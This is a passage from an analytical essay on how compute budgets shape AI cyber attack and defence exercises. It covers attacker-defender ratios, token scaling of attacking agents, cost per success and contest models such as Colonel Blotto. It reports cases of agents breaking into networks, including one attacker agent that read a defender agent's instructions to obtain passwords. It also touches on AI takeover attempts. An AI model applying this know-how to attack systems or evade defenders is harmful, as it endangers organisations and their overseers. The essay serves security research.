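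The costs also limit how far the budgets can be scaled down, because an attack has a minimum cost that doesn't shrink with the budget. The gang in the example above had $10,000, enough for almost 60 median runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. Dividing the budgets by 20 left it with $500, which still covers a median run by either Astra model. Dividing by 100 would leave $100 for the attacker and $1,000 for the defender. The ratio would still be 10, but at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs cost more than $100, so the attacker would often run out of money before finishing, a problem the real gang wouldn't have.

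A designer can avoid this by shrinking the target along with the budgets, or by not shrinking the attacker's budget. At $168 a run, there is little need to shrink it. Attacking 1,000 networks as well protected as Zero Energy would cost about $168,000, which qualifies Zhuo and colleagues' claim that agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost. That sum is trivial for a government and cheap next to paying human experts, but a small gang would have to choose its targets carefully.

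### Giving the defender what it really has

Adding a live defender makes a test more realistic only if the defender resembles a real one. *Certifying Ghosts* cites the experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues introduced in the first section. It reports that AI defenders cut attackers' success to between 0 and 55%, and that a small model running on an organisation's own hardware matched a frontier model and detected the attacker ten times faster. The details of the experiments are less encouraging than this summary.

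On the six- and 30-machine networks, the researchers gave attackers 60 minutes. On the more complex corporate and military-style networks, they set no time limit and gave the defender a 30-minute head start, which they describe as a common convention. They also deliberately gave the two sides unequal knowledge. The attacker began with the network's outside addresses and its own machine, while the defender had maps of the whole network, administrator passwords and the monitoring tools. Claude Opus 4.6 always attacked, and either Opus 4.6 or the small model alias2-mini defended.

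| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | 11 of 13 machines taken, 4 h 11 min | 6 of 13, 12 h 9 min | 11 of 13, 4 h 45 min |
| Military-style | All taken, about 48 h over several sessions | 0 of 15, 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15, 4 h 39 min |

The 55% appears to come from the corporate network, where the attacker took six machines against Opus and 11 with no defender. The attacker still won against Opus, because it gained control of the system that manages every user's account. The defender had changed all the main passwords and blocked more than 6,000 attempts to guess them, but it had not changed the factory passwords on its own monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system, searched the logs, and found a new administrator password in plain text among the defender's commands. Even so, the defender tripled the length of the attack,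 and in a real company the eight extra hours might be enough for a person to notice.

The range of 0 to 55% also leaves out the weakest defences. On the six- and 30-machine networks, the attacker took 60 to 70% of the flags when only one machine had a defender. The claim about faster detection comes from the corporate network, where alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes and Opus after about two hours. That makes alias2-mini roughly six times faster, not ten, but it left the old passwords in place and made no measurable difference to the outcome.

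alias2-mini's success on the military-style network was mostly luck. It put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones under attack, watched the wrong part of the network, and never detected the intruder. The attacker was kept out by strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, which others had set up before the exercise and which were not part of alias2-mini's budget. Opus, by contrast, detected the attacker on that network after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later.

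The test may have been unfair to the small model, since the researchers developed and tested the defenders' instructions with Opus and did not adapt them for the small model. They also ran each defending model only once on each of the corporate and military-style networks, and they say that single runs aren't enough. The attacker was noisy even though they had told it to be stealthy, so they think their results probably overstate how well defenders detect attacks.

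These results and those in Zero Energy are not enough to tell whether a live defender would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra's fastest run in Zero Energy took more than five hours, much longer than the 48 minutes the Opus defender needed to find and shut out an intruder on the military-style network. But on the corporate network, the defender took about two hours to notice the attacker and never shut it out. Astra is also a much stronger attacker than Opus 4.6 and might be quieter.

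Real defenders do have this kind of inside knowledge, but it can leak. In an early run, the attacker and defender shared a machine, and the attacker found the defender's instructions, which included passwords, and used them to get past its defences. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. The defender's 30 minutes of preparation is harder to match to a real company's situation. Companies have months to change their factory passwords, and many never do. But few have a frontier AI agent working only on their network from half an hour before an attack.

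*Certifying Ghosts* also reports tests on two real products, so the targets at least were realistic. An attacking agent achieved 79% of its objectives against an unprotected humanoid robot and 75% against a robotic lawn mower. The figures fell to 14% and 8% with the Robot Immune System installed, a defence system made by Mayoral-Vilches' own company, Alias Robotics. But the system combines an AI defender with a firewall and other conventional protections, so the tests don't show how much of the drop was due to the AI.

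### Whether a guessed ratio decides the result

Critics can say that a "realistic" ratio is a guess, and that the guess may determine the result before the exercise starts. The hospital example had a ratio of 10 because it counted only the $100,000 spent on protecting patient records. Counting the whole security budget would have made the ratio 60, and counting only what the hospital spends on watching its network at night might have made it less than one. A designer could defend any of these ratios as realistic, and a designer with a product to sell or a danger to publicise will prefer the one that helps their case.

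Converting staff time into compute adds another guess. If an hour of a security analyst's time costs $85, the same money would buy about 100 million tokens from Claude Opus 4.6 at the July 2026 prices given earlier. A budget in dollars treats the two as equal, though nobody knows in general which would do more to protect a hospital.

In the corporate network, the outcome depends heavily on which model the designer assumes a typical firm would use. The defender saves about half of the firm's machines with a frontier model, but none with a small model run on the firm's own hardware, which the designer might choose on the assumption that privacy rules require it. Both assumptions are plausible, and better instructions for the small model could completely change the second result.

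Supporters of unequal budgets reply that other people can check a guess once the designer has stated it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, for example, stated the head start they used, so others can criticise it. If an exercise assumes that firms install fixes within two weeks, a critic can point to UK figures showing that only about a third of businesses have a policy of doing so. Critics can also use police reports and the accounts of arrested gangs to correct an estimate of what attackers spend. If the designer publishes the ratio and its sources before running the exercise, it is much harder to choose a convenient ratio afterwards.

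If people use the results to predict real attacks, equal budgets are also a guess about what the two sides have. This guess is usually worse than a ratio chosen to match a real threat, because it isn't based on any evidence about their resources.

Checking works best for common crimes, where researchers can test the prediction as well as the assumptions. If an exercise implies that a fifth of firms with a certain level of protection will lose data in a year, researchers can eventually check that figure against insurers' records and surveys. There is no record of past AI takeover attempts to compare with. Researchers could still check some of the assumptions, such as how much computing hardware governments and companies own, but they couldn't know whether they had left out the most important resource.

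## The case for testing many budgets, and what extra compute buys each side

When nobody knows how much compute each side would really have, researchers can test many amounts instead of guessing one. An exercise that gives each side a single budget, whether equal or unequal, doesn't show how the result would change with other budgets. Supporters therefore want researchers to vary both sides' budgets and report the result for every combination in a grid.

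Some made-up numbers show what a single point can hide. Suppose each side can have 6.25, 25 or 100 million tokens, and the attacker breaks in this often:

| Defender's budget | Attacker has 6.25M | Attacker has 25M | Attacker has 100M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25M | 45% | 55% | 65% |
| 25M | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 100M | 35% | 45% | 55% |

If quadrupling the token budget helps the attacker by 10 percentage points but the defender by only 5, which side usually wins can depend on the budget tested. For example, a team that gave both sides 6.25 million tokens could report that the defender usually wins, while a team that gave both sides 100 million could report that the attacker does. The result can change even when the budget ratio stays the same. Against a defender with four times its tokens, the attacker would break in 40% of the time with 6.25 million tokens and 45% of the time with 25 million.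 Experiments would need to test whether compute really helps the two sides unequally.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied a different problem, text and images designed to trick a model into breaking its instructions, and plotted results against both sides' resources. Letting the model reason for longer usually made these attacks less successful, with important exceptions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) later found that this mainly helped models that already resisted such attacks fairly well. In cybersecurity, researchers have mostly varied one side's budget at a time, usually the attacker's.

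### How attackers improve with more tokens

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security-related abilities, gave attacking agents much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can only hold a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's agents also had a tool that condensed their earlier history. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. AISI's agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

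AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, which means that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Going from 2 to 50 million takes 4.64 doublings, so

gain per doubling = (30 − 5) ÷ 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points

If the trend continued, the success rate would be about 35% at 100 million tokens and would reach 50% at about 660 million. The trend must level off eventually, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. But an evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would have judged this model nearly harmless.

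Longer attacks show a similar pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the 32-step attack The Last Ones and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Newer models made a bigger difference than extra tokens. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, completed 9.8. So a defender with ten times the attacker's tokens but a much older model might be worse off than the ratio suggests.

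A small budget can also hide an ability completely. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. It also estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. For the best current models, that length rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget goes from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress looks faster at the larger budget, where the trend over the past year's models is about 60% steeper.

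### Where the extra tokens stop helping

More compute doesn't help with everything. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared results on seven sets of tasks, two of them in cybersecurity. On 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models examined were still improving at 50 million tokens, though the paper counted a gain of as little as one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On a set of medical questions, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens also added about 0.3 points.

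AISI's explanation is that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes. An attacker usually can, because it can see whether an exploit worked, but a defender watching a network often can't, because a lack of suspicious activity may mean that there is no intruder or that nobody has noticed one. If AISI is right, this is a reason to expect extra compute to help attackers more than live defenders.

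The evidence that feedback matters is mixed, though. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to the same question, and told some of them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, repeated tries added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On three of the other four sets they tested this way, feedback made no statistically significant difference to the final success rate. They didn't run the comparison for cybersecurity, where all the models learned whether they had succeeded.

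Results from a large collection of tasks may also be a poor guide to a contest on a single network. AISI found that a task which takes a human ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. In a collection of short and long tasks, each increase in the budget therefore lets the AI complete some more tasks, and the average rises smoothly. But a single network might be nearly impossible to break into with 20 million tokens and fairly easy with 40 million. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates agents that use more compute because they take on larger tasks from agents that spend more relative to what a human would cost for the same task. A designer who assumed 5.4 points per doubling on every network would be confusing the two.

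Results also depend on how an agent divides its tokens between runs. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, McFadyen and colleagues estimated that a single long run succeeds 65.7% of the time on average, while at least one of ten shorter runs with the same total budget succeeds 72.0% of the time. Splitting the budget helped only once the total reached between 5 and 10 million tokens, and it helped newer models less. An attacker facing a live defender might benefit even less from restarting, since each failed attempt is another chance to get caught.

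### An experiment on both roles

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested how budgets affect attack and defence. For attack, they used the 39 hacking puzzles of Cybench. For defence, their agents searched a fictional company's security logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. They ran each puzzle and question three times and capped the agent's spending on each attempt.

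They conclude that spending more improves attack, whereas defence depends more on choosing the right searches. Their clearest example is DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model. Its success rate on the attack tasks rose from 76.1% to 86.4% when the spending limit increased from $0.80 to $2.10. Its score on the log questions rose only from 73.0% to 73.9% when the limit doubled from $2.10 to $4.20.

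These two comparisons use different methods. For attack, the researchers took the finished $2.10 runs and counted how many had succeeded before spending $0.80. For defence, they made new runs at the higher limit, and luck alone could have raised or lowered the score by several points.

The defending agent didn't use the extra money. It spent a total of $43.50 at the lower limit and $39.29 at the higher one, averaging less than 50 cents per attempt, well below either limit. On attack, the higher limit raised total spending from $30.43 to $48.88. Some defending runs also hit a separate limit of 250 messages, including 14 of the 93 at the higher spending limit. So raising the spending limit didn't help this agent, but the experiment doesn't show what more work would have achieved.

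Some of the other models don't fit the pattern. Here the researchers compared each full run with the same run cut off at $0.80, for both roles.

| Model | Attack: $0.80 limit → full run | Log questions: $0.80 limit → full run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.4% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.1% | 74.1% → 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% → 43.9% | 73.8% → 77.8% |

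GPT-5.5 gained more points on defence than on attack, but it also had more room to improve on defence. The extra money let it recover 31% of the attack points and 27% of the defence points it was missing at $0.80. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 42% of its missing points on attack and 30% on defence, a much smaller contrast than between its raw gains of 18.8 and 2.6 points. V4 Pro's attack result can't show how performance scales with budget, because the researchers had capped that run at $0.75 from the start.

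Another weakness of the log questions is that current models may have seen the answers in training, because Splunk, the company whose search software the agents used, published the logs in 2017. When Kassianik and colleagues gave the models only the questions and no tools, GPT-5.5 still scored 54.9% and Opus 4.8 scored 50.0%. A model that remembers an answer doesn't need more compute to find it, which would make the defensive curve look flatter than it should. Other models scored below 20% on this check. The researchers did not report a score for V4 Flash, so it is unclear whether memory explains its flat result.

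Even without this problem, answering questions about an old attack is only a small part of defending a network. The agents didn't have to decide whether an attack was happening or stop it, and nobody was trying to evade them. They also couldn't break anything by making a bad change. They got hints after wrong answers, and for 23 of the 31 questions they started with the answers to earlier ones.

### Finding flaws before the attacker does

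Defenders can also spend compute before an attack, by looking for flaws in their own systems and fixing them. The search is much the same work for both sides, so in principle extra tokens should help both. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, concludes that defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers spend exploiting them. He compares this to cryptocurrency mining, where success depends on computing work. His estimate of $12,500 for one run of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones is probably much too high, since it prices all 100 million tokens at $125 per million, including cached text that costs far less. A lower price would not change his argument, which depends on how the two sides' spending compares.

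The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, replies that the comparison with mining is wrong. A miner who does enough work is certain to find a solution, but a model searching a program for flaws eventually runs out of useful paths to explore and is then limited by its ability rather than the number of attempts. If he is right, a defender who searches until a model finds nothing new has little to fear from an attacker using the same model, however much the attacker spends. An attacker with a better model could still find flaws, and every change to the program gives both sides something new to search.

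Both could be right at different budgets. Attackers' results on AISI's puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, so on hard problems extra searching may stay useful well beyond what most defenders spend today. Nobody has measured when it stops being useful for a typical company's systems.

Using AI to search for security weaknesses is already cheap enough for most organisations to try. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of their own research platform. One model found a five-step way to reach other users' data for under £150 in tokens. The whole project used less than £1,000.

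People's time was the scarcer resource. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest method to set up, but many of the "critical" problems it reported were minor or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort through them, so this method took the most staff time. Agents that tried to break in gave more reliable results, because a successful break-in proves the flaw is real. A defender who doubles the token budget for reading code may mostly get twice as many reports for the same few engineers to check.

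The software around the model can matter more than the budget. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked several agents to find a flaw in each of the same ten real programs and produce an input that triggered it. Three of the agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. One of these succeeded on all ten programs for a total of $8.58, while another succeeded on only five and cost $49.34. Failed runs often go on for a long time, which probably explains part of the higher cost. Each agent ran only once per program, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a nearly sixfold difference in cost.

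### Fixing what the search finds

Repair also improves with extra attempts, up to a point. In *Learning from Repair Experience*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe EvoRepair, a system in which agents try to fix known flaws over up to 15 rounds and keep notes on what worked. With GPT-5-mini, it fixed 57 to 105 of 230 flaws in the first round, depending on what help it started with, and 215 by the end. Most of the gains came in the first several rounds. Without the notes, repeated attempts fixed 194.

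So extra compute seems to help repair much as it helps attack, though these conditions were favourable. The researchers told the agent where each of the 230 flaws was and used automatic tests to determine which ones it still had to fix. A real defender has to find the flaw first and may have no test that shows whether the repair is complete. EvoRepair also fixed 174 of a different set of 200 flaws, where the agent had to find the faulty code itself, but the agent had a description of each flaw and a report of the crash it caused.

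Studies of smart contracts disagree about which part of defence is hardest. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best agents scored 43.7% at exploiting flaws, 37.5% at detecting them and only 23.4% at patching them. *EVMBench*, as quoted in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, had concluded that finding flaws, not repairing them, was the main difficulty. *CyberChainBench* uses flaws from real thefts, while *EVMBench* uses flaws from code audits. If repair is harder, giving a defender more compute for searching will lengthen the list of known flaws without making the contracts much safer.

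A live defender has to keep up with events, and more money can't easily remove that limit. *BlueSTAR* estimates that the raw-log defender described in the first section would cost $37 million a year. Even the best model tested could process the logs only about a quarter as fast as they arrived, and only 3.8% of its alarms were correct. Running several models at once would increase the speed, but probably wouldn't reduce the false alarms.

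A small amount of well-directed compute did much better. In one of BlueSTAR's tests, a defender that followed fixed rules lost all five flags to an attack whose signs were too faint for the rules to catch. Adding a model that read short summaries of the logs saved all five. The researchers did not compare budgets for that model, so the result doesn't show how much more a larger one would have helped.

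### Cost per success

Attackers and defenders can't work out how much to spend from a success rate alone. Irregular proposes using cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 100 attempts cost $2 each and four succeed, the cost per success is $50.

AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget per attempt grows. With a very small budget, almost every attempt runs out of money before it can succeed. A somewhat larger budget lets many more attempts finish, but beyond a certain point, most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong and won't recover. Cost per success falls as long as doubling the average spending more than doubles the success rate, and rises after that.

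Kassianik and colleagues' attack runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash appear to be on the rising part of the curve. With the $0.80 limit, about 89 of 117 attempts succeeded for $30.43, or $0.34 per success. With the $2.10 limit, about 101 succeeded for $48.88, or $0.48 each. The 12 additional successes cost about $1.54 each. The researchers report figures three times as high because they divide the cost of all three attempts at each puzzle by the number of puzzles solved, not the number of successful attempts.

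The best budget for an attacker depends on whether they need a particular target. In AISI's illustration, the model with 2 million tokens per attempt uses 40 million tokens per success. With 50 million per attempt, it could use up to 167 million per success, or somewhat less if successful runs stop early. A criminal who will accept any victim should therefore prefer many small attempts, but an attacker who needs one particular target may have to use a long one, because short attempts never succeed at some tasks.

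Defenders can do the same calculation for repairs. Hu and colleagues divide the percentage growth in fixes by the percentage growth in cost after each round, and stop when the result drops too low. If a round raises the cost by 20% and the number of fixes by 5%, the result is 0.25. Any result below 1 means the average cost per fix is rising, but another round may still be worthwhile if the remaining flaws are dangerous.

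### What a full grid would cost

Measuring how both budgets affect a contest takes many matches. Three attacker budgets and three defender budgets make nine combinations. Running 30 matches for each takes 270 matches, almost 12 times as many as the 23 that Balassone and colleagues ran.

That still gives imprecise results. If the attacker wins about half of 30 matches, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.18

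or about 18 percentage points either way. In the made-up grid at the start of this section, the attacker's success rate at equal budgets rose from 45% to 55% as both budgets grew. An experiment with 30 matches per combination couldn't reliably detect that change. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 385 matches per combination, or nearly 3,500 in total.

Researchers can get more precise estimates by pooling the 270 matches. Each attacker budget appears in 90 matches, so the difference between the largest and smallest budgets has a margin of error of about 15 points. That is small enough to detect the attacker budget's 20-point effect in the made-up grid, but not the defender budget's 10-point effect. A grid of this size would often miss the smaller differences that determine which side benefits more from compute.

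With budgets of 6.25, 25 and 100 million tokens, the whole grid of 270 matches would cost at most about $20,000 at the price given earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, about $85 per 100 million tokens. With DeepSeek V4 Pro at its July 2026 price, it would cost less than $300. Time is a bigger problem than the token bill. If each match took 15 hours, about the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, running them all would take nearly six days on 30 copies of the network. The results would also apply to only one network and one pair of models. Testing ten networks with two possible models on each side would take 40 times as many matches and cost up to $800,000 at the Opus price.

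The researcher could save money by running the attacker only at its largest budget and then counting how many attacks had succeeded by each smaller limit, as Kassianik and colleagues did. This would take 90 matches instead of 270. The bill would fall by less than half, to about $11,000, because the remaining matches have the most expensive attackers.

This shortcut works only if neither side knows the attacker's limit, since an attacker that expected to run out of tokens might take more risks. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) applies the same method to 945 attacks of up to 15 rounds each. The success rate rises from 0.3% after one round to 5.1% after five and 11.4% after fifteen. The paper warns that such figures may differ from the success rates of new attacks, because changing how the test checks for success can change when an attack stops and what the attacker learns. The shortcut doesn't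 work for the defender's budget, because if the defender had run out of tokens halfway through, the attacker would have faced a different network from then on.

Researchers can also choose more carefully which budgets to test. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) compares AI systems that choose security measures for an organisation with a fixed amount to spend. The mathematically best choices stood out most in AI judges' scores at a moderate budget, and much less when money was very tight or very plentiful. These budgets paid for security measures, not compute, but the same could happen in a contest. If two attackers always fail at the smallest budget and always succeed at the largest, researchers can't tell from those matches which is better. A few trial matches would help them avoid spending most of their money at those budgets.

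People who disagree about which combination of attacker and defender budgets is realistic can each look up their own in a grid of results and see whether the disagreement changes the outcome. If the attacker wins at every plausible combination, they don't need to agree on which one is realistic. The grid doesn't show which combination is realistic, so it can't replace research into what real attackers and defenders have.

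Testing many budgets works only if they include realistic ones. A government, or an AI system with access to a large data centre, could use far more than 100 million tokens on one target. AISI is trying to predict results at high budgets from runs at lower ones, but says it is still an open question whether this is possible. Simple predictions can fail badly. For example, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a researcher who had tested only those budgets could easily have concluded, wrongly, that more tokens wouldn't help.

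## Whether focus on one target outweighs the defenders' larger total

An attacker with far less compute than the defenders can have more of it at the target it attacks. In the first section's example, the defenders had 100 times the attacker's compute but spread it evenly across 1,000 targets, so each target had only a tenth as much as the attacker. Economists and military theorists modeled such contests long before AI agents existed. In their models, an attacker that focuses on one target can beat defenders with a much larger total, but fairly small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result.

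### A thousand targets

Call the attacker's whole budget A. The attacker spends a on one target, and the defenders have spent d on protecting it. A simple and popular formula for who wins is

chance of a break-in = a ÷ (a + d)

Economists call this the lottery form because it works as if each side bought tickets and one was drawn. Equal spending gives each side a 50% chance of winning.

If defenders split 100A evenly over 1,000 equal targets, each target gets d = 0.1A. An attacker who spends everything on one target then has a chance of A ÷ 1.1A, or 91%, of breaking in.

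If the defenders spend a tenth of their money, 10A, on work that protects every target at once, such as fixing a program that all of them run, the other 90A gives each target 0.09A of its own. Each target then has 10.09A of protection, and the attacker's chance falls to 9%, although neither side's total has changed.

If the defenders shared even 0.9% of their spending, d would equal A and the attacker's chance would be 50%. In this arithmetic, a dollar of shared defence protects as much as 1,000 dollars of local defence.

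The most doubtful assumption in the example is that a unit of shared work protects each target as well as a unit spent there directly. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010), a survey of these models, makes the same assumption about shared spending, which it calls "infrastructure investment". If shared work is only a tenth as effective as local work, the 10A of shared work adds 1A at each target, and the attacker's chance is 48% instead of 9%.

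The example also makes every target equally valuable, so the defenders have no reason to concentrate their budget too. If only ten of the 1,000 targets mattered, defenders could spend half their budget on those ten. Each would then have 5A of protection, and a focused attack on one would succeed 17% of the time, even without any shared defence. The attacker could still get into one of the other 990 targets about 95% of the time, but would gain little.

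### When the attacker should spread out

If the defenders split their total evenly and share nothing, the attacker does better to spread its budget than to put it all on one target. A tenth of the budget matches the defence at one target and gives a 50% chance of breaking in, while the other nine tenths would add only 41 percentage points. If the attacker uses 0.1A on each of ten targets, it can expect five break-ins, and the chance of at least one is 99.9% if the attempts are independent. If it spreads the budget evenly over all 1,000, it has about a 1% chance at each and can expect 9.9 break-ins.

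This depends on the formula. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, use a more general version with an exponent, r:

chance of a break-in = aʳ ÷ (aʳ + dʳ)

The higher the exponent r, the more reliably the bigger spender wins. An attacker who outspends the defence two to one wins 59% of the time if r is 0.5, 67% if r is 1 and 80% if r is 2. The table gives the chance of at least one break-in somewhere, again assuming independent attempts.

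| Exponent | No sharing: attack one target | No sharing: attack all 1,000 | A tenth shared: attack one target | A tenth shared: attack all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | over 99.9% | 24% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 91% | over 99.9% | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 99% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.001% |

When the defence is strong, as in the last two columns, an attacker should spread its effort across many targets if the exponent is below 1 and focus on one if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the choice hardly matters. When the defence is thin, an attacker may do best by attacking an intermediate number of targets. With an exponent of 2 and no sharing, attacking ten targets again gives five expected break-ins and a 99.9% chance of at least one.

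A low exponent makes shared defence less effective against many small attempts. At 0.5, an attacker who makes 1,000 tiny attempts can expect about ten break-ins despite the shared 10A, because each attempt has a 1% chance of success even when it is vastly outspent. The criminal described earlier is in this position, making money from thousands of $5 attempts that nearly all fail.

Nobody seems to have measured the exponent, r, for AI attacks, but a test with one target could estimate it. The odds of a break-in (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal the spending ratio raised to the power r. If quadrupling the attacker's budget raises its success rate from 20% to 50%, the odds rise fourfold and r is 1. If the rate rises to 80%, the odds rise sixteenfold and r is 2. AISI's illustrative model, which went from 5% to 30% with 25 times the tokens, would have an r of about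 0.65.

That figure implies that spreading out works better, but it is an average over many tasks. An attack on a single well-secured network needs some minimum spending to work at all, so the exponent could be far higher. If an attacker split $168, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, among 1,000 such networks, they would have 17 cents for each and would almost certainly fail at all of them.

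### The Colonel Blotto game

If the exponent is so high that the bigger spender always wins, the contest becomes the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Two players each divide a fixed budget among several battlefields without seeing the other's split. Whoever spends more on a battlefield wins it, unspent money is worthless, and each player wants to win as many battlefields as possible.

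Roberson (2006), in *The Colonel Blotto game*, solved the version with unequal budgets. With 100A against A and 1,000 targets, the attacker wins on average

1,000 × A ÷ (2 × 100A) = 5 targets

The defenders' best plan is to spend a random amount, from nothing to 0.2A, on each target, so that the attacker can't tell which ones are weak. The attacker ignores about 99% of the targets, spends an average of 0.1A on each of roughly ten others, and wins half of those. Kovenock and Roberson call this a "guerrilla warfare" strategy. The attacker could also spend 0.2A on each of five targets and be practically certain of winning them all.

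The defenders would need a much larger total to stop this. By the formulas in Kovenock and Roberson and in Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, the attacker still expects to win one target if the defenders have 500A, and 0.4 of a target if they have 800A. It wins nothing only when they have 1,000A, enough to match its entire budget at every target. Without shared defence, then, the ratio of the defenders' total to the attacker's that guarantees safety equals the number of targets. This is the clearest theoretical support for the view that focus outweighs a larger total.

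In the game, the attacker can't see where the defenders have spent their money, but a real attacker can often scan for weak targets before choosing. Random spending is useless against an attacker that scans first, and the defenders' best plan is then to put 0.1A on every target. The attacker can narrowly outspend them at nine targets, compared with an expected five when it chooses blindly.

### When losing one target means losing everything

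In a Colonel Blotto game, the result depends on how many battlefields each side loses, but in some conflicts losing one is enough to lose everything. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the example of an island surrounded by dikes, where the height of the lowest dike determines whether everyone floods. He called this a "weakest-link" problem. Electricity grids, pipelines and computer networks can have the same structure.

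Clark and Konrad (2007) used the lottery formula to analyse a contest between an attacker who needs one break-in and a defender who must hold every target. Neither side has a fixed budget, so each decides how much to spend based on how much it values winning. The contest at each target is independent of the others. According to Kovenock and colleagues, the attacker's best plan is to attack every target equally.

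Under their formulas, if there are 1,000 targets and the defender values complete safety 1,000 times as much as the attacker values a break-in, the defender spends 1,000 times as much and holds each target 99.9% of the time. But the chance of holding all of them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the attacker usually wins. If the defender values safety only 100 times as much, its best plan is to spend nothing about 90% of the time, because complete safety costs too much.

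The attacker's advantage here comes from having 1,000 independent chances. Kovenock and colleagues report that if whoever spends more on a target always wins it, the attacker never does better by attacking more than one. The defender can choose a level of protection at random and apply it everywhere, so an attack that fails at one target would fail at all the others. The same may be true of targets that run the same software, since an exploit that fails on one will often fail on the rest. The attacker also loses this advantage when an attack needs many successes.

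Kovenock and colleagues tested both versions on 96 students at Purdue University. Attackers and defenders divided tokens among four targets without seeing each other's choices, and the attacker needed to win only one. Under the lottery rule, attackers should have covered all four targets, but they did so less than 25% of the time. More than half the time, they attacked at most one.

The mistake of focusing on one target did not lower the attacker's chance of success by much. When the attacker's prize was small, the theory predicted that the attacker would spend about 3.2 tokens per target and the defender about 16.1. At those levels, attacking all four targets succeeds about 52% of the time, while putting all the attacker's tokens on one target succeeds about 44% of the time. Attackers and defenders also both spent more than the theory predicted. An AI attacker may not divide its budget in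 the best way either, so an exercise would need to record the split.

### What happens when both sides spend more

These models hold the totals fixed, but AI is enabling both sides to search more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that when attackers and defenders increase their investment together, the growth first favours the attacker and later the defender, both in ground invasions and in searches for software flaws.

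For software, they count the flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. If a system has N flaws and each unit of effort finds one on average, then, until either side has found them all,

flaws only the attacker knows = attacker's effort × (N − defender's effort) ÷ N

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody introduces new flaws during the search, and that each extra unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none are left. With 1,000 flaws and defenders who always make 100 times the attacker's effort, the formula gives:

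| Attacker's effort | Defenders' effort | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 900 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Eventually the defenders have found nearly every flaw, and the attacker can find few that the defenders haven't fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as good as one along half of it, because an attacker can walk round the half-built wall.

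However, the defenders may never reach that point. Garfinkel and Dafoe's counterexample is a ship that shoots down incoming missiles. If every interceptor has some chance of missing, doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the number of missiles that hit the ship. An AI that watches a network and misses a fixed share of attacks would have the same problem, even if searching the network's software for flaws eventually favoured the defenders.

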